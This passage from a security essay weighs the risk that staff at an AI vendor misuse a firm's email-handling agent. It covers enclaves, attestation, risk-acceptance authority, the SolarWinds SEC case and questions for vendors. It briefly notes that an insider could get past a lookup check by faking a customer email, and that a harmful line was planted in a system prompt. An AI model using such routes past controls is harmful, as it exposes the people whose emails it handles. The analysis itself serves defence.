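Tools also send data out of the enclave. When Private Processing searches the web, it sends the search terms in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward them to a search company. Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each user prompt to five searches, and it doesn't attach the user's identity. The searches from one prompt can still total 500 characters, which is enough for a name, an address and a medical condition.

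The white paper's threat model dismisses data theft through prompt injection on the grounds that features built on the system "do not share any data with anyone else". That is no longer quite true of a system with web search, and it could never be true of an agent whose job is to write to people.

Memory causes another conflict. Private Processing keeps no conversations, so the user's phone resends the history with every request, but the inbox agent may work at night with nobody connected. The agent could store its notes encrypted, and the firm's key service would unlock them only for software with a valid attestation. That service would have to run around the clock, and its rules for releasing keys would become another target for an insider.

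Google and Meta also try to prevent an insider from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine. This protects occasional users better than it protects an agent. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is compromised and the system spreads requests evenly. If someone makes ten requests, there is about a 1% chance that at least one reaches that machine. The inbox agent handles 200 emails a day, or 73,000 a year, so even at one request per email, about 73 requests a year would reach it. If the machine also handled a long-lived credential, a single request would be enough to expose it.

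Frequent updates make it harder to audit the software recorded in the public logs. Meta releases a new version of its base software every week. A full audit takes 12 engineer-weeks, so auditing every release would occupy 12 people full time. Meta makes most of the software available to researchers, but it may wait about 90 days to share a release containing a security fix that other companies have asked it to keep confidential. A dozen more versions could appear in that time.

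Researchers also can't see the contents of Meta's models and system prompts, because Meta keeps them private and logs only their fingerprints. If an insider added a harmful sentence to a system prompt, as happened with Grok, researchers could tell from the log that the prompt had changed but not how.

Private model files pose a similar problem. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a largely favourable comment on Apple's original design, mentions an attack that swaps a model's weights as the system loads them. Meta has since moved to a file format that can't carry executable code, which closes one route, but a model trained to misbehave would still load normally.

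Vendors also monitor their services for abuse, and human reviewers need to read what the filters flag. Google runs its automatic safety checks inside enclaves. Meta hides even the amount of traffic to its classification models, so that staff can't infer the models' results from it. Automated filtering can work without exposing the text to anyone, but then a reviewer can't check whether the filter was right or investigate a customer who uses an agent for fraud. If the vendor releases flagged messages for review, the reviewers become insiders with access to some of the most sensitive messages.

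### A stronger design for the inbox agent

Apple's, Google's and Meta's services all run their makers' own products, so the firm can't move its inbox agent to one of them, but it can use some of the same ideas.

The firm could keep the database credential in a connector on its own network, so that the vendor never holds it. The connector could also use the firm's own mail records to enforce the rule that each lookup must match the sender of a recent email. That rule did nothing against an insider when it ran in the vendor's harness, but on the firm's side it would limit an engineer who controlled the harness to the records of customers who had just written in. The engineer could still get around it by sending an email in a customer's name, but only for one customer at a time.

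If the vendor offered confidential computing, the connector could check the harness's attestation before answering and refuse any release the firm had not tested. The model would need the same protection, since it reads the same emails. An ordinary administrator at the vendor would then have no obvious route to the records or the credential.

The firm should still rate the remaining risk as Low and keep the row in its threat model. Meta designed its system to keep insiders out, but the auditors still found ways in before launch.

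The connector doesn't depend on any of this, so the firm could build it now. It would not protect the emails themselves, because the harness and the model have to read them. Until the vendor can process them in an attested environment, some of its staff may be able to read them too.

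## Is accepting the risk justified, and who may accept it?

A customer can reasonably accept some risk from vendor insiders, but only after taking the easy steps that reduce it. A vendor can't accept that risk on a customer's behalf. This is easy to miss because the usual argument for acceptance conflates the vendor's decision to run a platform that some of its staff can access with the customer's decision to send its data there.

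### The argument for acceptance

1. Somebody has to operate and repair the service, so somebody needs privileged access.
2. Removing the risk completely is impossible, or costs more than it saves.
3. Lesser controls, such as approvals and logs, make abuse rare and traceable.
4. The vendor has strong reasons of its own to prevent abuse.
5. It is therefore reasonable to accept the risk that remains.

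Repair work justifies less access than vendors often claim. Meta's engineers maintain a service for WhatsApp without logging in to the machines that process messages. Someone must be able to change the software, but that doesn't mean support staff need routine access to customers' emails.

No known design removes the whole risk. Whether a stronger design costs more than it saves depends on whose savings count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor has 1,000 customers and there is a 5% yearly chance that an insider steals data from all of them. Each theft would cost each customer $50,000. Customers pay the vendor $5,000 a year, and their contracts limit compensation to one year's fees. A redesign would cut the yearly chance to 1% and cost $1 million a year.

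| | Loss from one theft | Average yearly saving from the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $5 million | $200,000 |
| The 1,000 customers together | $45 million | $1.8 million |
| Everyone | $50 million | $2 million |

Leaving aside lost business, the vendor would spend $1 million to save $200,000, so it would reject the redesign and accept the risk. The customers would gain by paying for it, since each would spend $1,000 and save $1,800 on average. But no customer can buy the redesign alone, and most will never hear that the vendor considered it.

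The claim that abuse is rare and traceable needs evidence from the vendor. A log that administrators can't alter makes some abuse traceable, but, as the Ring case showed, a lack of known incidents doesn't mean abuse is rare.

Vendors have strong reasons to prevent abuse, as the cost of the Coinbase bribery shows, but a company that fears the cost of an incident also has a reason to delay disclosing it.

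Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish who may accept the risk. That requires a further premise, that whoever accepts the risk either bears the loss or has the informed agreement of the people who do.

### When the customer bears the loss

Vendors can reply that customers agreed to a contract that sets out who pays. But in the example, each customer recovers a tenth of its loss. Compensation also can't undo the exposure of private emails, and the people who wrote them never signed the contract.

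Liability is more useful as an incentive. If the contracts raised the limit from one year's fees to five, a theft would cost the vendor $25 million. The redesign would then save the vendor an average of $1 million a year, enough to cover the redesign's cost. A customer who negotiates a higher limit may therefore benefit even if no theft happens.

Another reply is that customers choose what the agent can access. OpenAI holds that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. Holding customers responsible is fair for the permissions they grant, but less fair for the vendor's internal access rules, which they neither write nor see.

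### One insider, many customers

A customer's risk register records only that customer's loss. With the same figures, each of the 1,000 customers has an average loss of $2,500 a year before compensation, which looks minor, and a $50 million theft doesn't appear in any of their registers.

If the 1,000 risks were unrelated, about 50 customers would suffer a theft each year. If one insider can reach everybody, most years pass without any theft, but about once in 20 years all 1,000 customers lose $50,000 each. The average annual loss is the same, but a vendor that could easily pay $250,000 in compensation every year might go bankrupt if it owed $5 million at once, or $25 million under the higher limit, so the contract is least reliable in the worst case.

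The vendor can limit the loss from a single theft by dividing up access. If no employee can reach more than 50 customers, one theft costs at most $2.5 million instead of $50 million. The vendor's directors should approve the combined risk, because nobody outside the company can add it up.

### Controls that customers cannot inspect

Customers can ask for evidence about controls they can't test. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* advises organisations to request assessment plans and results from outside providers. It defines an independent assessor as one free of conflicts of interest. OpenAI suggests asking vendors for their threat models and past security audits before connecting their services to an agent.

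This only partly answers the objection, because audits go out of date quickly and a small firm can't afford to commission one. But it can read an audit the vendor already has and ask which findings are still open.

### Acceptances that pile up

Each acceptance can be reasonable by itself while the total is not. Suppose a company has accepted 40 unrelated risks, each with a 2% chance of causing an incident this year:

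chance of at least one incident = 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

Nobody formally accepted the combined 55% chance of an incident. To notice that, someone has to review the accepted risks together as well as individually.

More frequent reviews can make oversight worse. AEGIS requires a monthly review of every critical risk, so a company with ten critical risks would need 120 reviews a year, and the people responsible would soon stop reading the paperwork. Limiting how many risk acceptances can be open at once would help more.

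NIST allows an organisation to drop the expiry date if continuous monitoring keeps the responsible official well enough informed, but the official must still acknowledge from time to time that the risk remains acceptable. The firm with the inbox agent has no way to monitor emails that a vendor engineer reads on a screen, so its acceptance of that risk still needs an expiry date.

### Who has the authority to accept

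AEGIS gives more serious risks to more senior people:

| Level of risk | Who approves | What they need | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Security lead | An entry in the threat model | Yearly |
| Medium | Chief information security officer | A signed acceptance statement | Yearly |
| High | Chief information security officer and governance board | Acceptance and documented compensating controls | Quarterly |
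| Critical | Board of directors | Acceptance by the board | Monthly |

AEGIS rates a malicious administrator as Critical, so only the board could accept that risk. That rule is sensible because a security lead shouldn't be able to commit a company to a loss that could ruin it.

The weakness is that the risk rating determines who approves. In the AEGIS matrix, a catastrophic event is rated Critical if its likelihood is medium, High if it is low, and only Medium if it is very low. Lowering the likelihood by two levels would move the decision from the board to a single security officer, and likelihood is what people know least about in insider misuse. When the likelihood is a guess, a company could choose the approver based on impact alone.

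The firm's own entry shows how much the rating affects who may accept a risk. It lists the vendor-insider risk as Medium, which on this scale requires only the security chief's approval. MATRA's tables rated the same risk Very High, which would probably require the board's approval. Tom Baker, the managing director, signed the entry, and he ranks somewhere between the security chief and the board.

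Clinton, of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that accepting risk is "an act performed by humans with the authority to accept it". Anthropic uses agents for some of its compliance work, such as reading vendors' answers to security questionnaires and flagging new subcontractors that Anthropic might object to. An agent can also propose a new score for a risk, but that score goes to a person who can accept it.

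A person should decide whether to accept a risk, because an agent has no job or budget to lose if the decision turns out badly. But Clinton's rule doesn't prevent a manager from signing whatever the agent drafts. Managers should at least be able to explain in their own words what could go wrong and who would be harmed.

### What the standards require

Under the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001, the risk owner decides whether to accept a risk. According to High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 6.1.3 Information Security Risk Treatment*, risk owners approve both the treatment plan and the acceptance of any residual risk, and the decision is then recorded in the minutes of a management meeting. In Advisera's *6.1.3 (f) and acceptance by top management* (2020), one consultant interprets the standard as letting top managers accept risks on the owners' behalf if they follow what the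 owners have defined. A manager who never asked the owner would not meet that condition.

US federal agencies use a stricter rule. Each system has an authorising official, a senior person who formally takes responsibility for running it at an acceptable level of risk. CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces the requirement that this official authorise the system before it starts operating. Under NIST's framework, a representative may analyse the risk and prepare a response, but the authorising official may not delegate the decision to accept the risk.

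In the firm's entry, Ana Reyes owns the risk and Tom Baker accepted it. ISO/IEC 27001 would require Reyes's approval. Under the federal rule, if Baker were the authorising official, only Baker's decision would count. The firm can satisfy the purpose of both by having Reyes and Baker sign.

The federal framework also separates the vendor's decision from the customer's. An agency that runs a system issues an authorisation to operate. An agency that uses somebody else's cloud service can issue an authorisation to use, which accepts the risk to its own information and lists any dates or events that trigger a review. NIST gives the customer's official the same level of responsibility as an official who authorises a system to operate. This arrangement is the clearest answer to who may accept the risk, and a private firm can copy it. The vendor's approval covers running the service, and the customer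 needs its own approval for using it.

NIST also tells the official to consider risks to individuals and other organisations. This helps the people whose emails pass through the agent, but it doesn't give them a say in the decision.

### What the EU rules require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until they can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, even if accepting the risks would be cheaper. They must then add controls for whatever they can't eliminate, and give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. The article doesn't specify who in the company judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.

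These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An agent that drafts replies to customers probably won't count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness could.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, companies that make the most capable models agree to set criteria in advance for which large-scale risks are acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Their security goals must cover insider threats, but people can still argue about which insiders to include, as happened with Anthropic's 2025 standard. The code mainly addresses catastrophic harm and stolen models, so a vendor could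 follow it fully and still give too many employees access to customers' emails.

### SolarWinds and its risk acceptance forms

A written risk acceptance can later become evidence against the company that wrote it. SolarWinds sells network-monitoring software to businesses and governments. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in its main product, Orion. Nearly 18,000 customers received the altered versions, and the attackers then targeted about 100 of them. The attackers were not insiders.

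The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging in its *Complaint* (2023) that they had misled investors and customers about the company's poor security. SolarWinds used Risk Acceptance Forms to record risks that fell outside its guidelines, and Brown was usually one of the two people who approved them.

In September 2020, an engineering manager submitted a form asking Brown and others to accept "the risk of legacy issues in the Orion Platform". The manager explained that new security issues had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve". The SEC describes this as a request for approval, which doesn't establish that anyone signed the form. The attackers had already begun inserting their code that February, so the form can't have caused the intrusion.

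The manager cited the number of engineers rather than the size of the risk. A staff shortage can justify fixing some flaws later, but that defers the risk rather than accepting it. The next month, an employee wrote that SolarWinds could not fix all its known flaws within five years, even if it hired heavily. Accepted risks build up this way when a company uses acceptance to reduce its workload.

The SEC used the form to argue that managers knew about specific problems while the company disclosed only general ones. SolarWinds had told investors that its systems were vulnerable to risks including natural disasters, power loss, hackers and "employee theft or misuse". Almost any company could publish the same list, and a customer could not learn from it how many SolarWinds employees could misuse their access.

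Two further allegations concern customers who asked direct questions. In 2019, a customer wanted information about security testing before it would buy. Brown allegedly wrote to colleagues that he had described partly mitigated issues to this customer as mitigated. In November 2020, a cybersecurity firm asked whether SolarWinds had seen Orion behave suspiciously before. An employee said it had not, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." If these accounts are accurate, customers need evidence to rely on a vendor's answers.

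The case ended without a trial:

- **July 2024:** A judge dismissed part of the case.
- **April 2025:** SolarWinds asked for judgment on what remained. According to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025), it argued that the SEC now admitted that the company had routinely followed the policies in dispute.
- **June 2025:** The SEC replied that a jury should decide whether the defendants' explanations were credible, as MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025) reported.
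- **Summer 2025:** The parties reached a preliminary settlement, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*.
- **20 November 2025:** The parties agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, which prevents the SEC from bringing the same claims again.

Neither side admitted wrongdoing or recovered its costs. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC attributed the dismissal to "the exercise of its discretion" and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No jury tested the allegations, and the dismissal set no rule on how much legal weight a risk acceptance form carries.

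Avoiding such forms would probably protect a company very little, because the SEC also relied on emails, presentations and chat messages, which exist with or without a form. A form with a real justification and an expiry date could help a company show that it had made a considered decision. The greater danger is a form that contradicts what the company tells investors or customers.

### What the firm should ask the vendor

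The firm with the inbox agent can't measure how likely a vendor employee is to leak its emails, but it can work out how high the chance would have to be to change its decision. Suppose a serious leak would cost the firm $500,000, and hosting the whole agent itself would cost an extra $80,000 a year. If self-hosting removed the risk entirely, which is generous, then:

break-even chance = yearly cost of the alternative ÷ loss from a leak = 80,000 ÷ 500,000 = 16%

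That calculation counts only the firm's own loss. If the leak would also do $1 million of harm to the people who wrote the emails, the break-even chance falls to about 5%. The firm should use the lower figure, because otherwise it would be ignoring harm to its customers, as the vendor did in the earlier example.

The vendor knows how many people have access and how many customers each can reach, and these numbers largely determine whether the real chance is above or below 5%.

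| Question for the vendor | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| How many people, including contractors, can open the firm's emails or credentials? | A dated count for each role |
| How many customers can one of those people reach? | The access rules, and an auditor's test of them |
| Who accepted the risk of insider misuse, and until when? | The approver's job title and the expiry date |
| Which audit findings are still open or only partly fixed? | The auditor's own report, with the status of each finding |
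| How soon will the vendor report suspected misuse? | A deadline in the contract that starts at suspicion, not confirmation |
| What will the vendor pay if an employee misuses the data? | The liability clause and its limit |
| Will the vendor announce new models and subcontractors in advance? | A notice period in the contract |
| What records of activity can the vendor send? | A demonstration using the firm's own account |

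Clinton similarly advises companies to ask vendors which controls they can show working today. The details matter even when a vendor offers good records. In July 2026, Anthropic's formal audit logs did not include Claude Cowork activity, and the separate record stream that customers could set up included the text of prompts by default. A firm that turned on this stream without checking would give its own security staff a second copy of any customer emails in those prompts.

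The firm shouldn't expect a full answer to every question. But it should not send the vendor customers' emails if the vendor won't say how many people have access or won't promise prompt notice of suspected misuse. The firm would have no basis for judging the risk and might learn of a theft too late to revoke anything.

### What to withhold from the agent

The firm can make several changes without the vendor's help. The most valuable is to keep the database credential in a connector on its own network, as the previous section described.

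The firm can also give the agent a separate mailbox that receives only customer enquiries. Password-reset links for the firm's other accounts would then go to a different address, which the agent's email credential can't open. If the firm deletes each message from the agent's mailbox after a week, the credential gives access to about 1,400 emails at any time instead of several years' worth. The vendor would need to delete its own copies just as quickly.

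Some customers will still write about illness or debt, and no filter will catch every such email. The firm can offer a phone number or web form that bypasses the agent, and mention it wherever it publishes the email address.

The firm also needs to practise shutting the agent down, both by stopping its tasks and by revoking its credentials. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave an issued token working, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop a task already under way. The firm should record who can carry out both steps at night.

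### What to record as the firm's own risk

After these changes, the single entry for the vendor insider should become two, because the firm can monitor one route and not the other.

| Field | Customer records | Customer emails |
|---|---|---|
| What an insider could still do | Use the harness to look up customers who have just written in | Read any email that the platform is processing or storing |
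| Residual risk | Low | Medium |
| Monitoring | The firm compares the connector's log with incoming email every day | None that the firm controls |
| Who would bear the loss | The firm and the customers concerned | The firm and the people who wrote or appear in the emails |
| What the vendor would pay | At most one year's fees | At most one year's fees |
| Decision | Accept until 30 June 2027 | Accept without monitoring until 30 June 2027 |
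| Condition | The connector stays on the firm's network | The vendor supplies an independent audit report by 31 March 2027 |
| If the condition fails | Disconnect the database | Stop sending emails to the agent and answer them by hand |
| Approved by | Ana Reyes and Tom Baker | Ana Reyes and Tom Baker |

The fallback for emails would double the firm's reply times, so Reyes should check in February whether the audit report is coming. If nobody has planned for the extra work, the firm will be tempted to extend the deadline, which would make the condition meaningless.

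Reyes and Baker can accept the financial loss to the firm, but not a loss of privacy on behalf of someone who emails about a medical condition. Signing off on the risk also doesn't release the firm from data-protection law. The firm should therefore tell customers, before they write, that an outside company's AI system processes their emails and that some of that company's staff may be able to read them.
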